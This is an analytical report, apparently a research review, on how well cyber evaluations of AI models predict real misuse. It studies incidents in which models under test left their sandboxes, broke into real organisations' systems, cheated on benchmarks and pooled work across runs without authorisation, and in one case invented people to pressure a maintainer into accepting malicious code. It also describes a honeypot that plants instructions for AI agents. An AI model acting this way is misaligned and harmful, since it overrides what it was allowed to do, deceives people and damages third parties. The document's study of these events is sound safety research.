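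Capture-the-flag tests also leave out defence. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may be helping defenders too, and that tests of offence alone don't measure this gain. If defenders used a model to fix their systems faster, successful attacks could become rarer even if the same model scored higher on every offensive test.

### High scores without known misuse

Claude Mythos Preview is the opposite case from the espionage campaign, because its evaluations gave a strong warning and no known malicious cyber use followed. It solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave it, on every attempt, and AISI called it a "step up" from previous models. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber part of its system card, reports that it could find unknown flaws and develop working exploits with little human steering. Anthropic therefore limited access to vetted partners and used classifiers, programs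 that scan the model's activity for signs of misuse.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models. It said that safeguards greatly reduced the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks.

As with the filters on Fable 5.1, this does not show that the warning was wrong. The evaluations showed what Mythos Preview could do for someone with access to its full abilities. Anthropic then denied most people that access, so the warning may have helped prevent the misuse it predicted.

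When safeguards are in place, a year without a public case is only weak evidence against a warning. In the earlier hypothetical example, which assumed no safeguards, a correct warning had a 10% chance of public confirmation within a year. If safeguards stop nine out of ten of the attacks it warned of, that chance falls to 1%. Someone who was initially 50% confident in the warning should still be 49.7% confident after a year without a public case (0.99 ÷ 1.99).

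The absence of known misuse does not prove that the safeguards worked, either. Attackers may not have needed the strongest models, since cheaper ones were good enough for the victims they chose. Sperisen and colleagues make a similar point by contrasting the attention given to Mythos Preview with what publicly available models could already do. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, or the danger may have been smaller than the scores suggested. The published evidence is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

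A long period of open access in which capable attackers gained little from a model with the same scores could count against such a warning. Readers risk treating the warning as impossible to refute if they take every attack as confirmation and every quiet month as proof of good safeguards. Records of blocked requests would also help, because they would show whether attackers had tried to use the restricted models. Anthropic's September report says that persistent attackers continuously test its safeguards, but the company's statement about Mythos and Fable doesn't give the number of blocked attempts.

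The restrictions were not complete. Anthropic reports one case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. Distillation means training another model on a model's answers, and the new model may lack the original's safeguards. This case was not a cyberattack, but it could eventually give attackers some of the abilities Anthropic had tried to keep from them.

Intrusions have also led Anthropic to change its safeguards. After the espionage campaign, it improved its cyber classifiers and began to develop systems for detecting autonomous attacks early. After the Mexican case, it said its latest model was better at detecting misuse, according to VentureBeat. An attacker who tried the same methods with a later model would therefore have a more capable model but face stronger safeguards, so a failure could not be attributed to either change alone.

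## When models under evaluation broke into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested in a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within weeks, Anthropic and AISI reported that models in their tests had also acted against real people and organisations. These attacks show what models can do outside a simulation, but they reveal little about who will misuse AI, because no criminal or spy was behind them.

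OpenAI (2026) disclosed its incident on 21 July. It had reduced the models' safeguards for a test on the ExploitGym benchmark, and the models were trying to obtain the benchmark's answers. OpenAI concluded that the abilities AISI had measured in simulations "do apply in real-world settings".

### Whether earlier tests had pointed to it

The next day, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that it was not surprising that the models were capable of this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, conceded that the exact details would have been hard to predict. But it wrote that benchmarks and expert assessments had led it to expect that the best models, with safeguards disabled, could carry out this kind of attack. Its evidence included these results:

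- On ExploitBench, a Mythos model built a browser exploit that was more reliable than the best earlier human attempts.
- On AISI's ranges, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol consistently took over a simulated company network.
- On FrontierCyber, a benchmark from Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol found several unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices.
- On Epoch AI's own index of cyber capability, Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend.

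Each result matches part of what happened at Hugging Face, but none covers all of it. The cyber ranges, for instance, start the attacker inside an undefended network. Epoch AI was therefore using results on separate skills to judge a whole attack. The inference was reasonable, and the incident supports it.

Some of this evidence clearly predates the intrusion, since AISI had published its results for Claude Mythos Preview three months earlier. The timing is less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the intrusion. AISI's results for Sol were public by 21 July, when OpenAI cited them, but the intrusion had begun more than a week earlier. Epoch AI does not say when each result appeared.

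OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. No public benchmark covered that model. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol's scores were a sensible but indirect guide to its capabilities.

Epoch AI's index also weakens the argument slightly. If two models were far above the trend, extrapolating from older models would have underestimated them. Accurate expectations were possible only once testers had results for the new models, which left little time to act.

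Epoch AI claimed only that models could do this, and a July without a break-in would not have refuted that claim. These results therefore did not predict the event, even if they are cited afterwards. Predicting a break-in would have required saying beforehand how likely one was within a given period, based on estimates of how often developers test such models without safeguards, how well the test environments contain them, and how often a model tries to get out.

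It is also easy to pick the most relevant scores once the outcome is known. An attacker who can try many targets needs only one success, so low success rates would have been poor grounds for reassurance. But a sceptic could still have cited rates like those of GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's later comparison with GPT-6 Astra.

The best warnings concerned models' behaviour rather than their skill. Epoch AI mentions that when AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge, the model tried to get into the evaluation's own infrastructure. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, AISI also reported in July that all five leading models it tested had tried to cheat in cyber evaluations, at rates of 8 to 14%. About half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs involved attacking a system other than the intended target. OpenAI also had private evidence. One of its teams had noticed in late May that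 models were reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

### How many cases the searches found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic counted these as three incidents because four of the runs accessed the same organisation's systems. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

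Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. That helps explain why nobody noticed the three incidents sooner. The earliest was from April.

In August, while preparing records for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found more transcripts involving internet access that the first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. In September, Anthropic reported that the wider search had found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe.

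Dividing seven by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because the model had no reason to attack anything in most of those transcripts. A more useful figure would be the share of attack exercises with a working internet connection in which the model targeted a third party. AISI's data comes closer to this, because AISI deliberately allowed internet access in the relevant evaluation.

On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber evaluation with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 actions in total that were outside the scope of the test and directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5.

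| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The other models may still misbehave in some runs, despite the zero in the last row. They averaged fewer than nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in one run out of ten has a 39% chance of behaving properly in nine runs in a row. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

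AISI's rate of 1 in 12 is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. AISI's task was also hard, and a faulty prompt in some runs led agents to conclude that they couldn't solve it without going beyond its scope. Agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt was not the whole cause.

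The count also depends on how serious an action has to be to be included. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered these much less severe than the earlier incidents, so they do not contradict its September result.

Adding up companies' disclosures can overstate the number of separate failures. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations built by Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that several customers had cases arising from the same faulty scenario, in which a fictional company shared its name with a real website. Irregular puts the frequency at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

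METR (2026) announced in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The more runs the scan covered, the more reassuring this result is. Zero cases in 1,000 independent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 330, and zero in 100,000 with a rate of up to about 1 in 33,000.

### Easy targets and unknown flaws

According to Anthropic, Claude used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, in the three incidents the company disclosed in July. Irregular thinks the case involving its fictional company reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website was so poorly secured that most leading models could easily have attacked it. The incidents therefore add little to what capability tests had already shown, since Mythos Preview had completed a much harder simulated attack in April.

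The incidents are more informative about the victims. Cyber ranges are often criticised for lacking defenders, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Some real targets are evidently about as easy as the simulated ones. They may not be typical, however, since in one run a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it compromised a single company.

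The Hugging Face intrusion is much stronger evidence of capability. By Epoch AI's count, it required at least three previously unknown flaws in the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face. The models also used less advanced methods, such as logging in with details that someone had left exposed online. But they got deep into the systems of a technology company whose security team eventually detected and stopped them. No published range result had shown models doing this against active defenders.

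The conditions were unusually favourable to the models. OpenAI reports that the agents behind most of the activity used a very large amount of computing power. They also pooled their work across separate runs, which OpenAI had not authorised, and together they were far more capable than any one agent alone. Testers normally isolate each attempt, so an ordinary benchmark score would not have measured this combined ability.

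ExploitGym scores were a poor measure of what the agents could do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident came from that group. Most of the agents had already obtained correct answers by cheating, and OpenAI's grader did not check how they got them. A run could therefore have earned a point for a task the agent had not solved, without the score recording that the agent had broken into a real system, which is far more serious.

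In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The case shows that a model will attempt sustained deception of strangers without being told to, though not that the deception works. Many cyber benchmarks do not test for this kind of deception.

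### Complete logs without a criminal

These events have advantages as ground truth over almost every criminal intrusion on record. The testers know which model they used, which safeguards were off and what instructions the model received. They also have records of the runs in which nothing went wrong, whereas investigators of a criminal campaign usually see only part of one operator's work. Outsiders can check some of the evidence. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour in the OpenAI case. Critics of Anthropic's report on the Chinese espionage campaign had asked for this kind of access but had not received it.

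Testers can also restart a model from the middle of a recorded run to see what else it might have done. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped attacking once it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic later restarted that run, the model usually continued the attack. It may have stopped the first time by luck, which nobody could have learned from the original log alone.

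Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Such frequencies are almost impossible to get from real intrusions, because each happens only once. But Anthropic is cautious about applying them to the real world, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

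Even a complete log does not show why a model acted as it did. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had mostly believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew this explanation because it relied too heavily on Claude's own statements. Mythos 5's behaviour had hardly changed when it was given clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the AISI incident. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies.

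All this evidence concerns what models can do and how they behave when given a goal. The evaluation supplied that goal in every case, and no operator had to choose a victim, pay for computing power or risk arrest. In Murray and colleagues' formula for expected harm, the incidents therefore help estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, but not how many people will attack or how often.

The models also lacked protections an ordinary customer would have encountered. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. Open-weight models come without such filters. Epoch AI cites estimates that the open-weight model GLM 5.2 had cyber capabilities between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which had come out four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI declined to predict how long open-weight models would take to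 match Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, because those two models had broken the trend.

Public records sometimes mix such events with misuse. The AI Incident Database includes the AISI case in *Incident 1633*, so anyone using the database to count criminal attacks has to exclude it.

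## Missing data and selection bias in the known cases

When models under test attacked real systems, the testers could search their own records and count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Nobody can make a similar count for attacks by criminals and states. The known cases are the ones that somebody noticed, investigated and chose to publish, and they may differ from unpublished cases in ways that affect comparisons with evaluations.

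### The fullest public list

The most complete public list appears to be *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), which Miessler built in autumn 2026. By 17 November, it contained 289 attacks since January 2023 in which the attackers reportedly used AI or were credibly suspected of using it. Each entry is one operation that an AI provider, a security company, a government or the press has described, with a grade for the strength of the evidence that AI was involved.

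| Grade | Evidence of AI use | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states it, with evidence such as logs or recovered prompts | 146 |
| Strong | A credible company or agency infers it from traces such as AI-written code | 110 |
| Suspected | The evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim | 33 |

"Confirmed" refers only to the use of AI, not to whether the attack succeeded or whether a second organisation checked the evidence. An AI company's own logs are enough for the top grade. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers, while 201 have one and 31 come only from an incident database. At least 89 of the 146 confirmed cases therefore lack a second independent publisher.

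The list names the model in 119 entries, or 41%. For the other 170, researchers cannot tell which system card applies.

Many entries also have little to do with what cyber evaluations test. All five from 2023 involve faked voices or faces, including a fake kidnapping and fraudulent loan applications. These cases are relevant to research on fraud but don't show whether a model can break into a network.

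### Why the yearly counts are not attack counts

The list has 27 entries for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for the first ten and a half months of 2026. *AI Hacking Incidents* warns that these are counts of published reports, which reflect "what got noticed and written up". In simplified form,

entries = attacks × share recognised as AI-assisted × share published.

If 1,000 attacks had occurred in each year, a rise in the share that became public from 2.7% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 would have produced exactly 27 and 80 entries. The counts could also understate the growth, because investigators may stop mentioning AI as it becomes an ordinary tool, much as they seldom mention that an attacker used a search engine.

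A single publication can noticeably change a year's total. Two OpenAI reports account for eight of the 27 entries for 2024, five in February and three in October. The list dates these cases to the month OpenAI disclosed them, although the groups must have started using ChatGPT earlier. Delays also affect the most recent figures. Gambit first described the Mexican intrusion about two months after it began, so some attacks from autumn 2026 had probably not been reported by November.

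The list's figures on autonomy are somewhat more informative. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. These shares would stay the same if publishers reported twice as many attacks of every kind, but they would rise if publishers came to prefer stories about autonomous attacks.

That preference would have to be very strong to explain the whole change. If AI really carried out part of the attack in a constant 10% of cases, such attacks would have to be about seven times as likely as others to appear on the list to make up 45% of the 2026 entries. Models also became much better at long attacks in controlled tests over the same period. A real increase in autonomy is therefore the more plausible explanation for most of the rise, though the size of that increase remains uncertain.

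### Other databases

The AI Incident Database covers all kinds of harms and near harms from AI, so its numbering, which had reached 1697 by September 2026, does not measure cyberattacks. The newest entries at the time included cases of police officers using licence-plate readers to follow women, and a medical transcription tool adding a false claim of drug use to a patient's record. Local news had reported one of the police cases in October 2022, so a month with many new entries can partly reflect old events.

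The OECD's AI incident monitor uses AI-written summaries. One entry, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), covers Anthropic's entire analysis of 832 banned accounts. It also attributes disruption of critical infrastructure and major cryptocurrency thefts to the rise in AI-driven attacks, but the account data cannot establish those effects.

A second entry, the OECD's *AI Models Enable Unprecedented Cyberattacks, Raising Global Security Concerns* (2026), combines the hacking of hundreds of devices with the theft of government data. These sound like the firewall attacks that Amazon investigated and the Mexican intrusion, which were separate operations. The summary also lists Mythos among the models used, but Anthropic later reported finding no malicious cyber activity on Mythos. Readers could wrongly conclude from this entry that attackers had used one of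 the most capable models available. The OECD cautions that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

General databases of cyberattacks have a different gap. The one run by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, leaves out most failed attempts because it chiefly records events in which the attacker achieved a discernible effect, and each needs a published source. Miessler's list, *AI Hacking Incidents*, includes some failed attempts, such as a voice-cloning attempt against Ferrari, so dividing its number of entries by the number in such a database would not give AI's share of attacks.

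Internet scans suggest how much activity could be missing from all these sources. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed control consoles for ARTEX, the open-source attack framework. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after ARTEX was removed from GitHub.

Not every console represents a separate attack, since some probably belong to security testers or curious people, and one user can appear at several internet addresses. But if only 1% of the consoles had each supported one real operation, that would be 84 operations, more than the list's total for all of 2025. The scan would also miss any operator who had hidden the console from the public internet.

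### What publishers leave out

Even published cases are usually incomplete. Martin noted that Anthropic's September 2026 report gives no overall figures on misuse. Anthropic writes that AI carried out or coordinated the work in most of the operations the report describes, but without knowing how many other operations it found, readers can't tell whether this is also true of most misuse.

Anthropic's case studies give model families, such as Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but usually not the versions. Outside researchers have sometimes been more precise. According to Bot Mutiny, the group that attacked Argentine health care used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. CrowdStrike could identify the models because the attackers had left their systems open.

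Most of the victims in Anthropic's report are also unnamed, including an airline, an energy company and a North African government technology authority. Outsiders therefore can't ask them for their own accounts, as Bloomberg did with victims in Mexico, and it is harder to tell whether two reports describe the same attack. In July, for example, Microsoft had already described attacks through hotel Wi-Fi by the Russian group GTG-20006, under the name Storm-2945, so a database could easily count those attacks twice.

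Most accounts omit failed attempts, which researchers need to calculate a success rate. The logs that Cisco Talos recovered are an exception. One operator's log recorded about 1.9 million attempted passwords and no successful login. In another case, an AI assistant performed more than 4,200 actions over two long sessions but failed to take over a server. These failures would not normally have made the news. It is uncertain whether either operator was a criminal.

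Full logs are the rarest type of data. The September report includes indicators of compromise, which critics said were missing from Anthropic's report on the Chinese espionage campaign. However, no one can use these indicators to check how much of the work the model did.

Companies rarely explain each omission, but several legitimate reasons are plausible:

- **Privacy:** logs of an intrusion can contain stolen personal data. Guru and colleagues anonymised their account data so that readers could not identify the people behind it.
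- **Investigations:** publishing details could warn a suspect whom the police are still trying to find.
- **Liability:** a company that names a victim, or describes how its model helped an attacker, might be sued.
- **Misuse:** a complete log could serve as a manual. The maker of HexStrike-AI, a security-testing tool, withheld parts of it over a similar concern, according to the blog post *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*

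The wish to protect victims and avoid helping attackers explains some omissions better than others. A yearly total of disrupted operations would identify no victim and teach attackers very little, and the same is usually true of a model's version number. Companies may withhold totals partly because it is hard to define what to count, since one person can have many accounts and one operation can involve many people. They may also fear that a large number would look bad.

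Companies have reason to fear disclosing misuse, because a company that looks hard for it and publishes what it finds can appear to have the most dangerous product. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, predicted that some of the press would blame Claude for the September cases without mentioning that they were known only because Anthropic investigated them. He warned that companies would stop sharing such findings unless somebody encouraged or required them to continue.

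### How a case reaches the public

An attack has to pass through several filters before it becomes a known case, and each favours some attacks over others.

A provider's logs don't cover what an attacker does on another company's platform, and they can be misleading when an attacker uses stolen access. For example, criminals linked to ShinyHunters stole an AI access key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider's records would have linked that activity to the victim's account.

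An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no log with any provider. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will abandon commercial services if open models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards become too strict, or if most attacks do not need the best models. CrowdStrike's researchers saw attackers using older models in almost all cases, which is some evidence that the last condition already holds.

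If attackers move away from monitored services, misuse could appear to fall while it is rising. For example, if 80 of 100 attackers use monitored services one year and 60 of 150 do the next, providers would see a quarter fewer attackers even though the total had grown by half. Better safeguards could cause this shift, so a fall in detected misuse is not enough to show that they have reduced the number of attacks.

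Outside investigators depend heavily on attackers' carelessness. Talos acknowledges that its research was possible because attackers make mistakes and AI tools leave files behind. All four groups in CrowdStrike's study had left their AI systems openly accessible on the web. A hacker who attacked South Korean banks had left saved Claude Code sessions exposed in the same way. Gambit's account of the Mexican intrusion also relies on files from an attacker's server.

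The known cases are biased towards operators who protect their systems badly, but not all of them are unskilled. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that an established espionage group's controller intermittently exposed its target files and the transcripts of its agents.

Companies then choose which cases to describe, often the most notable ones, as Anthropic did in its September report. Such a report is unlikely to include a criminal who uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email, however common this is. What counts as notable also changes over time. An attack run mostly by AI was remarkable in November 2025, but a year later a company might not consider a similar one worth a case study.

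Security companies have a commercial interest in publishing alarming findings, which help to sell protection. Geller reports CrowdStrike's warning that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous within 12 months. CrowdStrike may well be right, and its commercial interest doesn't make its evidence false. That interest probably has a greater effect on which cases a company selects and how it describes them. It also gives a company little reason to publicise an attack that its own product missed.

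Independent confirmation would reduce this concern, but it is often unavailable. According to Bot Mutiny, neither CrowdStrike's report on the ARTEX campaign nor BleepingComputer's article about it cites confirmation from a victim or a government.

The record also depends on what victims notice, disclose and investigate. Some victims deny an attack, as several Mexican institutions did. Others never notice one, and many who do notice don't disclose it. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. Many companies also end an investigation once their systems are working again, without finding out whether the attacker used AI.

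The traces of AI use in a victim's systems can be ambiguous. Investigators look for signs such as inhumanly fast commands, but an attacker can avoid these by slowing the model down. Models may also get better at hiding their tracks. The most capable models could then be the least visible in the public record, and comparing evaluations with known intrusions would underestimate the models that evaluators worry about most.

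### A worked example

Differences in detection rates can strongly distort the public record. Suppose that 100 careless and 100 careful operations take place in a year, and that investigators discover 60% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. The public record would then contain 60 careless operations and 10 careful ones, so about 86% of the recorded operations would be careless, compared with half of all operations.

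Now suppose that nothing changes among the attackers the following year, but better methods allow investigators to find 30% of the careful operations.

| | Careless operations | Careful operations | Careless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took place each year | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Became public in the first year | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| Became public in the second year | 60 | 30 | 67% |

The number of known operations rises from 70 to 90, and the share of careful ones more than doubles. This could be mistaken for attacks becoming more common and attackers more professional. Anthropic's rising risk scores for banned accounts may also reflect better detection.

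If researchers knew the discovery rates, they could correct the record by dividing each count by its rate. In the first year, 60 ÷ 0.6 and 10 ÷ 0.1 both give 100, the true number for each group. But nobody has measured these rates for AI-assisted attacks. If the rate for careful operations is somewhere between 5% and 20%, the same ten cases could represent anything from 50 to 200 operations. The method can't estimate the size of a group that investigators never detect, because there are no cases to scale up.

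### Conclusions about skill and errors

In this example, the record would make AI-assisted attackers look less competent than they are. If careless operators check the AI's work less, the record would also exaggerate how often AI makes mistakes. If serious AI errors occur in 70% of careless operations and 20% of careful ones, the rate across all 200 operations is 45%. Among the 70 operations known in the first year, the rate is 63%, because 42 of the careless ones and 2 of the careful ones contain such errors.

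Operators who hide their files well may also be better at correcting errors like those in the Amazon and Talos cases, so the known cases are a poor basis for estimating how often such errors stop an attack.

Selection can also help explain why Anthropic and Talos disagree about how much an attacker's skill matters. A company looking for notable cases will naturally choose ones in which an inexperienced person achieved a great deal. Talos studied files that people had left behind, which include long, unsuccessful sessions that would never count as notable. Each finding could accurately describe its own sample even if neither describes attackers in general.

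The filters can even make unrelated traits look related. Suppose operations become public either because the operator was careless or because the damage was too great to hide. Most of the careful operations on record will then be very damaging, and researchers could conclude that careful attackers do more harm, even if care and harm are unrelated among all attacks.

Claude's prominence in the known cases may partly reflect which evidence is available. CrowdStrike found mostly Claude models in the four groups' systems, and much of the other evidence comes from Anthropic's own investigations. Attackers may favor Claude because it is good at programming. But Anthropic also publishes unusually detailed case studies, and Claude Code is one of several tools that leave logs on a user's computer. The number of known cases per model therefore cannot show which model helps attackers most.

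Selection bias mainly affects claims about what is typical, how often attacks succeed and whether they are becoming more common, which are the claims needed to test an evaluation's predictive validity. It affects claims about what is possible much less. If the evidence for the Mexican intrusion is sound, one operator stole data from several government bodies with the help of two AI models, regardless of how many other attacks remain unknown.

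### Honeypots and surveys

Researchers can collect some evidence without waiting for a company to publish a case. One way is to run a honeypot, a decoy computer that looks vulnerable but has no legitimate users, so almost anyone who tries to get in is worth studying. It records failed attempts as well as successful ones, and it can detect an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* describes a honeypot that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, has run to find AI agents. The system hides instructions in its text that an AI agent might follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore. It also measures how quickly a visitor replies, because a person usually takes longer than a model. By early 2025, after about three months, it had recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight potential AI agents.

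That is about one in a million, but it doesn't measure AI's share of attacks, because it compares a count of eight visitors with a count of attempts. Simple programs that constantly scan the internet can make thousands of attempts each. The result also predates most of the AI-run attacks on Miessler's list. An updated figure would be more useful, but honeypots would still miss attackers who choose their victims individually, and capable agents might recognise a decoy.

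The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey* asks a sample of organisations about breaches and attacks, including those that never became public. Its results therefore do not favour notable cases or depend on an AI company's willingness to publish. In 2025, 43% of businesses said they had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. The survey misses attacks that victims failed to notice, and most victims cannot tell whether the attacker used AI.

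Verizon's yearly study has more technical detail, but its cases come from whichever organisations contribute data, so it lacks the survey's main advantage.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes honeypots aimed at AI agents and a public exchange that would combine reports from model providers, cloud companies and others. The exchange could connect the parts of an attack spread across several services. It would do less to reveal attackers who used private models against victims who didn't report the attack.

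### Legal duties to report

Governments can also require reports. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. Some of the relevant laws apply to AI developers, and others apply to the victims of cyberattacks.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
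| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | Not required |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Organisations in important sectors | First warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 | Not generally required |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
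| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Reports go to the state |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Individual reports exempt from freedom-of-information requests |

The reporting duty in the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission is due to begin enforcing it in August 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's law, enacted in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal duty depends on a final rule from the government's cybersecurity agency, which moved its target date for the rule from October 2025 to May 2026.

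The reporting duties on AI developers would probably miss many of the attacks that would be useful to compare with evaluations. California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk. For a cyberattack, this means a model acted without meaningful human oversight and contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Chinese espionage campaign does not seem to qualify, because people approved its main steps and no known damage came close to $1 billion.

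The EU's definition is broader in some respects. A serious incident under it can involve severe disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A large theft of personal data might fall under the last of these, but regulators would have to decide how far a developer is responsible for what a criminal did with its model.

Victims' reporting duties apply regardless of which tools an attacker used, so they could cover many more attacks. This also means a victim can meet them without establishing whether AI was involved. If authorities published the figures, these reports would help researchers estimate the total number of serious attacks, but not the share that involved AI.

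A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to publicly disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors. These notices name the victim, which AI companies' case studies often don't, but they rarely contain the technical details that would identify the AI model used. The rule also doesn't cover government bodies, which were the main victims in Mexico.
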